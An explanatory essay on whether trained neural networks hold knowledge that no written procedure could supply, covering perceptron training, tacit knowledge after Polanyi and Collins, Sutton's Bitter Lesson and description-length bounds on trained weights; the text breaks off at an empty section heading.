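# Whether trained systems contain knowledge that could not have been written as a procedure

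## Trained components and three meanings of "could not be written"

A trained component is a part of a computer system whose behaviour depends on numbers set by an optimisation process. Examples include the large language models behind chatbots and the networks that label photographs or evaluate chess positions. In most other software, somebody decided on each rule and wrote it. Some people hold that training gives a system knowledge that no written procedure could have supplied, while others hold that a trained network is another program with an unusual history. They disagree partly because "could not have been written" has at least three meanings, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

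A *procedure* is a finite list of explicit steps that a machine can carry out. Long division is a procedure, and so is a web browser, though it has many more steps.

### How training works

A trained component consists of code, which people write, and *parameters* (or weights), which are numbers the code uses to compute an output. Training changes the parameters but not the code. For each example, the code computes an output, a second piece of code measures how far that output is from the right answer, and an update rule adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The parameter values when training stops are the *trained state*.

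In a small example, a unit has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, two weights, w1 and w2, and an offset b. It outputs 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b > 0, and otherwise 0. The task is to compute OR, so the output should be 1 whenever at least one input is 1. If the output is right, the update rule changes nothing. If the output is 0 and should be 1, the rule adds 1 to b and to the weight of each input that is 1. If the output is 1 and should be 0, it subtracts 1 from those same parameters. All three parameters start at 0, and training cycles through the four possible input pairs in a fixed order.

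| Pass | x1, x2 | Sum | Output | Right answer | w1, w2, b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 (correction) |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 (correction) |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 (correction) |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
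| 3 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 (correction) |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

A fourth pass produces no errors, so the state stays at w1 = 1, w2 = 1, b = 0. Four corrections have turned a unit that always output 0 into one that computes OR, without changing its code. In the Mark I Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt's team assembled at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in 1959, one could watch the weights change, because they were the settings of potentiometers turned by electric motors.

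But anybody who knows what OR means could have written 1, 1, 0. With those values, the sum is the number of inputs that are 1, so it exceeds 0 exactly when at least one input is 1. "Trained" describes where the numbers came from, so the fact that they were trained does not show that nobody could have written them. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave learning its first widely used mathematical definition in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). He describes a learned program as one acquired "by any means other than explicit programming". On this account, what the learner acquires is itself a program, and the definition leaves open whether explicit programming would also have worked.

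The code also limits what any trained state can achieve. Suppose the task is XOR, where the output should be 1 if exactly one input is 1. The case (0, 0) requires b ≤ 0, the two mixed cases require w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0, and the case (1, 1) requires w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0. Adding the two mixed-case conditions gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, hence w1 + w2 + b > −b ≥ 0, which contradicts the last condition. So no values work, and the loop would keep making corrections forever. When suitable values exist, a theorem from the early 1960s guarantees that this update rule reaches them after finitely many corrections. A person can write XOR in one line, and networks with a further layer of units between input and output can also compute it.

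### From three numbers to hundreds of billions

People who believe in unwritable knowledge are thinking of large networks, where the ratio of code to state is very different from the OR unit's. In *microgpt*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy presents a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains and runs a small GPT, the type of network behind most chatbots. The file contains the whole algorithm, and Karpathy regards everything else in larger systems as a matter of efficiency. His network has 4,192 parameters. According to *MicroGPT Demystifying LLMs*, production models have hundreds of billions but use the same core loop. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, counts about 8,000 lines of code for a complete chatbot with a web interface that costs around $100 to train.

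A person who wrote down one parameter per second would need more than three thousand years to write a hundred billion of them. The greater difficulty is that nobody would know which numbers to write. Each value in the OR unit has a reason that fits in a sentence, but if the values in a large network have reasons of that kind, they are hidden. The neuroscientists Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that a practitioner can inspect every weight and intermediate result and still be unable to explain how the network selects one Go move over another. The same practitioner understands the training code well enough to teach it.

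Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, compares trained programs with ordinary ones by asking what people do with them. Running them is much the same, since in both cases the machine executes a long series of instructions on some data. Making them, understanding them and proving them correct are different. With an ordinary program, even a huge one, one can usually find somebody who knows, or once knew, why a line is there. Nobody ever had that knowledge of a single weight, and the only explanation for it is the entire course of the training. This difference is real, but it concerns how people relate to the program and leaves open whether a trained program does anything that a written one could not.

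### Trained parts inside written systems

Trained components are usually part of a larger system that people wrote by hand. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, searches with a written procedure, a form of alpha-beta, that runs through moves and replies and skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. The search can rarely follow a line to the end of the game, so it needs a way to assign a value to the position where it stops. For years Stockfish used a formula that experts had built from chess concepts. In August 2020, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced an alternative, a small neural network that assigns the value. Both evaluators fed the same search, and users could switch between them in the settings. Version 16.1 removed the handcrafted formula, but the search remained written code.

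The distinction between written and trained components is not sharp. The developers had tuned the handcrafted formula by playing test games between versions of the engine, so it too came partly from trial and error. The first networks learned from values that a search of moderate depth had assigned to millions of positions, so a procedure supplied the right answers. For Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions and rescored them all with a network from another engine, Leela Chess Zero, so a trained component supplied the answers.

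Leela learned chess through *self-play*. Its early versions were given only the rules and were trained on games the engine played against itself. Other processes also produce trained states. An evolutionary algorithm makes random variants of a set of parameters, keeps those that score best, and repeats, without computing which direction each parameter should move. *Prompt optimisation* leaves a language model's weights unchanged and varies the instructions sent with each request, again keeping whatever scores best. The resulting trained state is ordinary text that anyone could read or could have typed, although finding wording that works may take many trials. Trained states are often hard to read, but they don't have to be.

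### A working sense of "knowledge"

One must define "knowledge" before asking whether it could have been written. A workable definition is state in a system that reliably produces correct behaviour on cases new to that system. Philosophers dispute whether such state counts as knowledge, but one can test for it.

By this standard, the OR unit is no evidence of knowledge, because training covered all four possible inputs and a list of four answers would have done as well. In larger tasks, training can't cover every input. The Mark I Perceptron, for example, had 400 photocells. If each is either lit or dark, there are 2^400 possible patterns, a number with more than 120 digits. No training run could include more than a tiny fraction of them, so any correct answer such a machine gives for a new picture was not stored in advance.

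Valiant's paper gives "reliably" an exact meaning. The learner receives random examples from some source and has to produce a program that recognises the concept behind them. For a chosen number h, which can be as large as one likes, learning succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, the program never gives a false yes and misses at most a fraction 1/h of the positive cases, weighted by how often they occur. An urn of marbles shows how a limited sample can support a guarantee about unseen cases. If there are S kinds of marble, 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough. For ten kinds and h = 100, that is fewer than 3,000 draws, after which one can be 99 per cent sure that the kinds not yet drawn make up less than 1 per cent of the urn, even if it holds billions of marbles. The guarantee no longer holds if the next marble comes from a different urn, or if a trained component is used in conditions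 unlike those of its training.

### The strict, compact and practical readings

If a trained component has knowledge in this sense, what would it mean to say that the knowledge could not have been written as a procedure?

On the *strict reading*, no possible procedure could do what the trained component does. Test results can't establish this, because however badly all known programs perform, an unknown one might do better. A single procedure with the same behaviour would refute it, and the network itself is an obvious candidate, since on a digital computer it runs as a finite series of explicit steps over a finite stock of numbers. A defender of the strict reading has to explain why the network doesn't count as such a procedure, or else turn to physical devices whose behaviour no program could reproduce. The relevant evidence is therefore argument about what computation is.

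On the *compact reading*, a procedure exists, but none is much shorter than the trained state, with length measured in bits. Lillicrap and Kording illustrate this with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has no known compact method for judging how good a position is. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that any small set of rules for playing Go well would leave out many others that together would still improve play a good deal.

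A single short program that performs as well as the trained system refutes the compact reading for that task. Evidence for the reading is weaker, because it consists of failed attempts at compression, and a short program may exist that nobody has found. Lillicrap and Kording report that, in the 2010s, networks that classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, did not readily shrink below about 100,000 free parameters. That is a small fraction of the millions of weights such networks commonly have, but still far more than anybody would call a set of rules.

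Most people who say that nobody could have programmed a system probably have the *practical reading* in mind, that no available author could have found and written such a procedure. Lillicrap and Kording note that people have long tried to distil Go into instructional books, largely without success, which is fairly good evidence about human authors. But the available authors change, so the claim can be true in one decade and false in the next. Available authors now include coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs in a loop. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, one such agent wrote a program that contained no neural network and reached the highest possible score in the video game Breakout.

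How much such a result proves depends on what information the program's writer had. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026) gives the agent that writes rules for controlling a fluid the same observations, actions, rewards and number of trials as the network that trains on the problem. In Lehmann's *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), language models wrote players for 20 unpublished games after reading each game's source code, whereas training had only 15 to 30 starting positions per game to learn from. Lehmann says this compares access to information more than it compares writing with learning. The games' rules were also already in code, and Lehmann allows that results may differ for tasks without a compact program.

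If the strict reading is true of a component, the other two are true of it as well. But neither the compact nor the practical reading implies the other. The compact reading arguably holds for the OR unit, since it is hard to think of a procedure much shorter than its three small numbers, but the practical reading fails because a schoolchild could have written them. The opposite case comes from cryptography. Valiant considers a function that encodes messages with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can write the function as a short program. If the cipher is secure, nobody without the key can work out that program, or even an approximation to it, in a feasible time, even after seeing the encodings of many messages they chose, and training on those same messages would fail too.

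## The view that training captures what no one can write down

Supporters of the practical reading often start from how hard some programs would be to write, as did the mathematician Alan Turing, who had helped define what a procedure is in the 1930s. Turing (1950) asked what it would take to program a machine that could pass for a human being in written conversation. He guessed that a billion binary digits of storage would be enough, and said he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would write about 1.1 billion digits if they never had to throw any away, so Turing thought a quicker method was desirable.

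Turing proposed programming only a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's mind contained little mechanism and many blank pages, so that it would be easy to program. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. This process is similar to evolution but should be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can guess which change would fix it. Turing also asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules determine how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that the rules that change are less sweeping ones, which hold only temporarily. In the OR unit, learning changes the weights but not the update rule.

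Turing expected that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict some of its behaviour. He did not claim that nobody could write the educated program. On his figures sixty people could, and the obstacle is the cost. (The Cyc project, which has paid people to enter common-sense facts by hand since 1984, is perhaps the nearest anyone has come to hiring the sixty.) Later writers gave a reason why the sixty might fail however long they worked, namely that nobody could tell them what to write. Put together from several authors, the argument goes like this:

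1. Experts perform tasks that they cannot describe.
2. A programmer can write only what someone can describe.
3. Training needs examples of a task, or a score for attempts at it, but no description of how to do it.
4. So a trained state can hold knowledge that no one could have written.

### Experts who cannot describe what they do

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi opened *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the example of recognizing faces. Most people can pick out a familiar face among a million, yet they usually can't say how. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026), which draws on Polanyi to argue for a computer memory its authors designed, retells his example of the police Identikit. A witness builds a likeness by choosing a nose, a mouth and a hairline from a stock of drawings. The kit conveys the face only because the witness can match each drawing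 against the remembered face, and the witness can't explain how they do this. Polanyi concluded that "we can know more than we can tell", and called such knowledge *tacit*. He also observed that a pianist who attends to his fingers falters, so experts who try to observe their own skill may disrupt it.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus went further in 1972. He criticized AI built from symbols and explicit rules, arguing, in Chuma and colleagues' summary, that skilled performance rests on know-how tied to a body and a situation, which rules cannot capture. If so, experts have no hidden rules for a programmer to uncover by interviewing them.

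The economist David Autor called Polanyi's remark "Polanyi's paradox" in a 2014 paper on employment. He used it to explain why computers had taken over routine work but made less progress with jobs that require judgement and persuasion, or jobs that require people to see and move about in unfamiliar surroundings. He described machine learning as an attempt to get round the paradox by inferring, from human examples, the rules that people apply but cannot state.

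Autor's description assumes that there are rules to infer, which Dreyfus denies. But if Dreyfus is right and experts don't follow rules, even unconsciously, programmers might still be able to write rules that reproduce what experts do. The motion of Mars involves no rule-following, yet astronomers write programs that compute where it will be next year.

The claim that experts can't describe what they do is easy to believe because anyone can test it by trying to explain how they recognize a friend's face. But this only tests whether people can describe their own skill, and a programmer may have other ways to find out how a task is done.

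### What a programmer needs to know

When Matsushita (now Panasonic) began to develop a home bread-making machine in 1985, its engineers could not mechanise the kneading. Ikuko Tanaka, who worked on the software, apprenticed herself to the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel. After imitating him for a while, she noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The team then spent about a year on trials of a prototype that reproduced the motion, partly with ribs inside the dough case. So someone other than the expert can describe the expert's skill, although here it took an apprenticeship.

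Programmers can also write a method for finding answers that they could not give themselves. The computer scientist Rich Sutton recounts in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, and that learning played no big part. Nobody had to describe the moves that would beat Kasparov, or even know them. The second premise is therefore true only in a weak form. Someone has to describe a method, but it needn't be the expert's, and its author needn't know what it will find.

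A defender might reply that, whatever is possible in principle, attempts to write down what experts know have gone badly. People usually cite Sutton's essay for this claim. He holds that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. In his account, this always helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but then progress levels off, and eventually a rival approach that uses far more computation overtakes it. He argues that this happens because researchers tend to work as if the computing power available to them were fixed, while its price falls exponentially. Over a period slightly longer than a typical project, methods that can use more of it gain the advantage.

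Speech recognition is one of Sutton's examples. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, statistical models that infer an unseen sequence, such as the words, from an observed one, such as the sounds. The statistical methods won, and over the following decades came to dominate the whole study of language by computer. In vision, researchers once had programs look for edges or cylinder-like shapes. Sutton says that modern networks instead use only convolution (applying the same small filter all over the image) and certain kinds of invariance.

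This is evidence that writing down experts' knowledge was a poor strategy for people whose computers kept getting cheaper. But Sutton contrasts human knowledge with general methods, and one of his two general methods is search, which people write by hand. In his chess example, one written procedure beat others. He comes closer to supporting the argument when he says that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that people should build in only the methods that can find and capture such complexity. If he is right about the complexity, no short description exists, which is the compact reading. However, he doesn't measure the complexity, and his examples concern which research programmes succeeded.

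### Learning from a score

Karpathy's version of the argument rests on the third premise. *Wasted large language models* (2026) recounts that he argued in 2017 that ordinary code was "Software 1.0" and neural networks were "Software 2.0", in which the instructions take the form of weights. He restated the idea in November 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) posted on his weblog. He says there that we can now write programs that "we could never hope to write by hand before". A programmer specifies an objective, such as accuracy in sorting pictures, and searches the space of possible programs for a network that performs well on it. The search is ordinary training, which updates the weights by gradient descent.

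For Karpathy, whether a task suits this kind of software depends on whether the results can be checked. One must be able to start afresh, make many attempts, and score each one automatically. An O'Reilly article summarizes the contrast as Software 1.0 easily automating what one can specify and Software 2.0 easily automating what one can verify.

This seems right but incomplete, and it is the strongest part of the case. A person who cannot explain how they recognise a cat can still label ten thousand photographs of cats. But scoring a system's output still requires some description of success. The rules of chess define checkmate exactly, so a few lines of code can score a game. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a tactful letter, so a developer who wants a network to write one has to collect ratings from people who recognise tact when they see it. Their tacit knowledge enters the system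 through those ratings. The O'Reilly article warns that verification might be harder than training.

Scores also carry little information. Turing pointed out that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments receives, roughly speaking, no more information than the total number of rewards and punishments. His example was the recitation poem "Casabianca", taught by yes-or-no answers, with a blow for every "no". Its first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has 33 characters including the spaces. If each could be any of 26 letters or a space, the line carries 33 × log₂ 27, or about 157 bits. A pupil with no knowledge of English would therefore need at least about 157 yes-or-no answers to learn it. Turing also wanted the teacher to be able to give the machine orders in a symbolic language. Training can work without a description, but having one may save many trials. Examples to imitate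 also carry far more information than a score, which is one reason developers train language models mostly on text.

### The step from "has not" to "could not"

With these repairs, the first three lines establish that training can give a system a skill that no expert has stated and no programmer has written. But the conclusion is that no one *could* have written it. That stronger claim needs a reason why the people who might have described the skill were bound to fail and, if it is meant to hold in the future, why their successors will fail too.

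In a 2010 book, the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why nobody has made it explicit.

*Relational* tacit knowledge could be stated, but nobody has taken the trouble to put it into words, or those who could have not told those who need it. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives the example of the TEA-laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Many scientists who first tried to build one worked from circuit diagrams and naturally stood the heavy capacitor, which was about the size of a car battery, on the bench. Their lasers did not work. Those who had spent time with a group that had a working laser copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the top electrode, which kept the connecting lead short and its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes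 of current) low. They could succeed without understanding inductance. People later understood why the mounting mattered and wrote it down. As a science advances, new knowledge of this kind keeps arriving, so there is always some that nobody has yet stated.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on how human bodies and brains work. A cyclist can't explain how to balance, but scientists who study cycling may be able to, and engineers may be able to build a machine that does it. Recognising faces, Polanyi's best-known example, seems to be at least largely somatic. If so, Collins would expect research to explain it.

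Chuma and colleagues describe a commercial system in which a trained component turns each face into a list of numbers that nobody can interpret. A written procedure then compares the list with stored ones by a majority vote among blocks of memory, and users can see how strongly the blocks agreed. The part nobody can explain is now the features rather than the matching, which the Identikit witness could not explain despite being able to name the features.

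*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals acquire it by living there. Collins and Thorne contrast a salute with a greeting. A person can reproduce a salute by repeating a movement, but a greeting has to change with the company and the occasion. The same greeting repeated elsewhere may come across as a joke or an insult. Collins sees no prospect of making this kind of knowledge explicit in the foreseeable future.

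The practical reading is weak for relational knowledge, since somebody can usually write it down once they see that others lack it. It may be true of somatic knowledge for now, but only as a claim about the current state of research, and the range of authors is widening. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that by November 2026 language models could directly write working weights for small game-playing networks. Collective knowledge is the most promising case for reading "could not" as more than "has not yet", but it is also the kind that training may fail to capture.

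### Knowledge that lives in conversation

Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of detectors. One called it professionally done, but they recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it further. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the journal's authors largely cited one another, and the paper read like a typical attack on relativity. One might turn the citation pattern into a numerical index, but it is hard to say where to set the cut-off. A filter based on what the literature already favours would also shut out every radical new idea. The physicists knew this, and one mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein.

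Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgements during a long apprenticeship, mostly by talking within small, closed groups of experts. Language models learn from text and don't take part in these conversations, so for now they can't acquire this collective knowledge. Even access to the conversations might not be enough. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and came to understand their field, but he reports that he still lacked something he needed to judge as they do, because he had never served an apprenticeship in physics as a whole.

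On this account, language models contain little beyond what people wrote down. Autor and Karpathy, by contrast, credit training with capturing knowledge that people never managed to write down. Both views can be partly right, because a text may display a skill without describing it. A network trained on novels can become good at grammar from the thousands of grammatical sentences in each one, although no novelist could have listed the rules. But a network trained on the early papers on lasers could not learn where to place a certain capacitor, because none of them mentioned its position. Training can therefore capture unstated knowledge only if it leaves a trace in the data, as much of it does.

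Collins and Thorne also ran a small experiment based on the Monty Hall problem. One of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. A contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to show a goat. The chance that A holds the car is still 1/3, so the chance for B is 2/3, and a contestant who wants the car should switch. In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still advised switching, though the contestant could see where the car was. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right. Collins and Thorne think that the models had learned from online discussion of Fraser's example, or that developers had corrected the answer by hand. To test this, they invented a new variant of the problem in April 2025, in which the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 language models they asked advised switching. All ten people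 whose answers they counted considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, in which case it is better to stay, because A holds a goat with probability 2/3.

The difference is striking, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Fourteen people replied, and Collins and Thorne set aside four of the replies, including a "yes" and a "no, don't change" that gave no reasons and did not mention goats. The question also does not say what the contestant wants, so a model that answered the standard puzzle chose a dull interpretation but made no error in probability. The models tested were those available in spring 2025.

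Collins and Thorne's explanation would also fit either success or failure by later models, because they predict that those models will pass once people have discussed the new version in print. Only variants that nobody has published can distinguish between the two explanations. Collins tried one in which the doors are opaque but the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". One success proves little, but it is hard to trace this one to anything people had already written. Other philosophers are readier to credit networks with tacit knowledge. Céline Budding, for example, argues that language models can acquire it in a sense that Martin Davies defined.

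### Skill that no expert had

All these cases concern skills that some person or community already had. A system trained by self-play may acquire skills that nobody had. Polanyi's argument does not directly apply to such a system, since there is no expert who knows more than he can tell. According to Chuma and colleagues, AlphaGo's networks trained on expert games as well as on self-play, so some of its skill may be human skill that the experts never put into words. The early versions of Leela Chess Zero had only the rules of chess, so they can't have learned their skill by imitating anyone.

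For self-play, the first premise has to change from "experts cannot describe it" to "nobody knew it". The political scientist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had already argued with Polanyi about such discoveries. Polanyi started from a paradox in Plato's *Meno*, that a person who knows the answer has no need to search, while a person who doesn't know it would not recognise it. He proposed that searchers have a tacit foreknowledge of what they are looking for. Simon replied in 1976 that a searcher needs only a generator to propose candidates and a test to recognise a solution. For example, mathematicians can say what would settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, although nobody has settled it. Simon also believed that the clues that guide a good search are rules of thumb that can be stated.

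Chuma and colleagues think that recent systems support only half of this. AlphaProof proposes mathematical proofs and learns from whether Lean, a program that checks each step, accepts them. In a later system, AlphaProof Nexus, language models edit the proofs, and its most capable agent solved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A generator and an exact test were evidently enough to find proofs that nobody had found before. But the strongest systems of this kind use valuations in learned weights to guide their search, and Chuma and colleagues conclude that what guides the search "cannot be stated". As with human experts, however, the evidence shows only that nobody has stated it.

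Self-play also weakens Turing's point about rewards. A single game still yields little information, but the written rules score it without a teacher, so a machine can play as many games as its computing resources allow. The rules of Go or chess already determine which moves are best, and a short program that examined every continuation would find them if it could ever finish. Training adds a way to find good moves with a feasible amount of computation. The practical reading then depends on whether any other author could have found an equally good method with feasible effort. Interviewing experts won't help such an author, but trial and error may. A coding agent can test its programs against the same game scores that a network trains on, and in Breakout, at least, that was enough to reach a perfect score.

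## The view that a trained system is one more procedure

Some people regard a trained network as one more program because it consists of instructions and numbers that a machine works through in order, and anyone who has the file can print it. They can still accept much of the case for unwritten skill, including that no expert described the skill and no programmer planned it.

### The printout

Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, trained networks small enough to print. They shrank images of handwritten digits to 10 × 10 pixels and allowed each weight only two values. Their largest network has 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and ten outputs, one per digit. It therefore has 100 × 128 + 128 × 64 + 64 × 10 = 21,632 weights of one bit each. If each of the 192 hidden units also stores the usual four normalisation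 constants as 32-bit numbers, these add 24,576 bits. The whole trained state is then 46,208 bits, or about four pages of hexadecimal digits.

With those pages and another page of instructions, a clerk could classify an image by hand. Nearly all the work is adding or subtracting one number for each weight, so at one step a second it would take about six hours. The clerk would follow a finite list of explicit steps and reach the same answers as the network.

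The four pages of numbers are laid out as data, but a programmer can rewrite them as the steps of a procedure. Each weight becomes an instruction, such as "add pixel 7 to total 12" for one value and "subtract pixel 7 from total 12" for the other. The result is an ordinary program of some 22,000 lines. The same conversion would turn a network with a hundred billion weights into a program of about a hundred billion lines. That program would be impractical to read, but it would still be a procedure, because the definition sets no limit on length.

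The strict reading fails for trained components that run on digital computers, because these computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, and a program can print any finite string of bits if the string is written into it. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, but a written program can do the same by calling a random number generator. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that an idealised network whose weights are arbitrary real numbers can compute functions that no program computes, because a single weight can encode an infinite table of answers. Analogue hardware doesn't obviously make such a network possible, since noise obscures all but the first few digits of any physical quantity.

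Somebody also wrote the procedure that produced the numbers. A training run follows the steps of the training code, as in the table for the OR unit, and a clerk with enough time could repeat it. On this view, the author of a training loop has written down the knowledge indirectly, much as the author of a program for the digits of π has written down the billionth digit without knowing what it is. The comparison is weaker for a network that learns from photographs, because its training loop is useless without them, while the program for π needs no input.

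### Dispositions that nobody wrote

In the 1970s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett reported a chess-program designer's remark that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". No line of the rival program's code contained anything like this. The designer was still describing something real, because the remark could be used to predict how the program would play. An opponent could usually count on chasing its queen around the board.

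Suppose an evaluator's author gives one point for every square a piece can reach. After each side has advanced its king's pawn two squares, White's queen can reach four squares, but from h5 it could reach thirteen. A program that maximises this score will tend to bring the queen out, even though its author was thinking only about the value of mobility in general and may never have considered the queen.

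Written programs, like trained ones, can therefore have tendencies that no rule in their code states. The two differ in how easy such a tendency is to trace. The programmer who wrote the mobility rule could probably find the cause in an afternoon and deduct points for early queen moves. In a trained evaluator, the same tendency may depend on thousands of weights, each of which also affects other judgements.

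### A thing that is its own simplest description

A defender of unwritable knowledge can give up the strict reading and defend the compact one instead. The mathematician John von Neumann suggested something similar in a 1948 lecture. Five years earlier, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown that a network of idealised neurons can produce any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in words. Von Neumann pointed out that the description might be the hard part. One can explain how to recognise a triangle, and perhaps a crooked or half-drawn one, but this is a tiny part of the general ability to see that two things look alike. He thought the wiring of the visual brain might itself be the simplest description of that ability, in which case a description in words could be longer and harder to handle than the wiring.

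Lillicrap and Kording draw a similar contrast for artificial networks. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They argue that this is because the world supplies most of the information. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns and children often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. Nobody could work these facts out from a principle, and people recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object.

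They also give a reason why a summary might not be enough. A physicist can replace the positions of many gas atoms with a temperature and a pressure because the atoms are interchangeable and the effects of past events on each one soon fade. In a brain, each cell may be unique and may carry traces of events going back to birth. Trained weights seem more like the cells than the atoms, since each has its own history of corrections.

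Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, is more hopeful about shorter descriptions. She cites work in which researchers could predict as many as 95 per cent of a network's weights from the other 5 per cent. The "lottery ticket" training method can also produce networks that perform as well as dense ones with a fraction of the weights. She concedes that the training data are not compact, but asks whether some set of statistics could stand in for them. These results make the description much shorter, but it is still long, since 5 per cent of a hundred million weights is five million.

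Part of this disagreement is about whether people could understand the description, which is separate from its length and harder to define exactly. Lillicrap and Kording stress that the compressed networks are no easier to understand than the originals.

### Measuring the length of a description

The *description length* of a string x, written K(x) and also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints x and stops, in a fixed programming language where every program marks its own end. A million digits of the pattern 010101… have a very short description, because a program can just print "01" half a million times. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no short description, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of tosses. At most about one string in a million has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string,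 since 2^20 is about a million. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the languages.

Now suppose that training is deterministic, so that the same code t, data d and seed s (the number that starts the random number generator) always give the same weights w. Let r be a fixed program that reads three strings, runs the first on the other two, and prints the result. Then r followed by t, d and s is a program that prints w. Writing |t| for the number of bits in t, its length is |r| + |t| + |d| + |s|. The shortest program that prints w can't be longer than this one, so

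K(w) ≤ |t| + |d| + |s| + c,

where c is the length of r, provided that each string marks its own end. Real runs are not always deterministic, because processors working in parallel may add numbers in different orders and round them differently. To apply the bound, one has to force a fixed order or count a record of the actual order as extra data.

For the largest digit network, the sizes are roughly these. The figures for the code and the seed are assumptions.

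| Item | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | 100 lines × 50 characters × 8 bits | 40,000 |
| Images | 25,000 × 100 pixels × 8 bits | 20,000,000 |
| Labels | 25,000 × log₂ 10 | 83,000 |
| Seed | one 64-bit number | 64 |
| Total for the bound | | about 20,123,000 |
| Trained state as printed | 21,632 + 24,576 | 46,208 |

Sakabe and colleagues decided when to stop each run by testing the network on 10,000 further images. Instead of those images, the bound can include a record of which pass through the data produced the chosen weights, which takes about ten bits.

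The bound holds, but it is nearly useless for this network because the printed state is already more than 400 times shorter. The state's 46,208 bits can specify at most 2^46,208 different networks, while there are 10^25,000, or about 2^83,000, ways to label 25,000 images with ten digits. The network therefore could not have fitted most arbitrary lists of labels, and it can fit the real labels only to the extent that they depend on the images in some regular way. About 1,000 of the bits are redundant because they only record the order of the units in each hidden layer, and reordering those units together with their connections changes none of the answers.

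For larger networks, the bound says more about where the information came from. Rearranged, it becomes

|d| ≥ K(w) − |t| − |s| − c,

so whatever the code and seed are too short to supply must come from the data. Take the 100,000 free parameters below which ImageNet classifiers did not readily shrink. At 32 bits each, they come to 3.2 million bits, which is 80 times the assumed length of the code. If no much shorter description exists, nearly 99 per cent of that information must come from the data. The labels alone could supply it, since choosing one of a thousand categories for each of a million photographs takes about ten million bits. The 100 lines of code do rely on large software libraries, but Karpathy's 200-line GPT suggests that the parts they need are fairly short.

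The deflationary view, that a trained system is one more procedure, has to account for the training data as well as the code someone wrote to train the system. When a network is trained on photographs, most of what it contains may come from the photographs, which nobody wrote as a procedure.

The condition that no much shorter description exists is the weak point, because nobody can prove it. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that every consistent formal system of the usual kind has a number L such that the system can't prove of any particular string that its shortest description is longer than L bits, though this is true of nearly all long strings. If the system could prove such statements for every L, a program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first proof that some string has no description of L bits or fewer, and print that string. The program consists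 of a fixed part and the number L, so for large L it would itself be a description far shorter than L bits, which contradicts the proof. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, note that on typical machines L is often no more than a few thousand bits, whereas leading AI models store terabytes. No proof could therefore show that such a model has no much shorter description.

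### Self-play and the missing information

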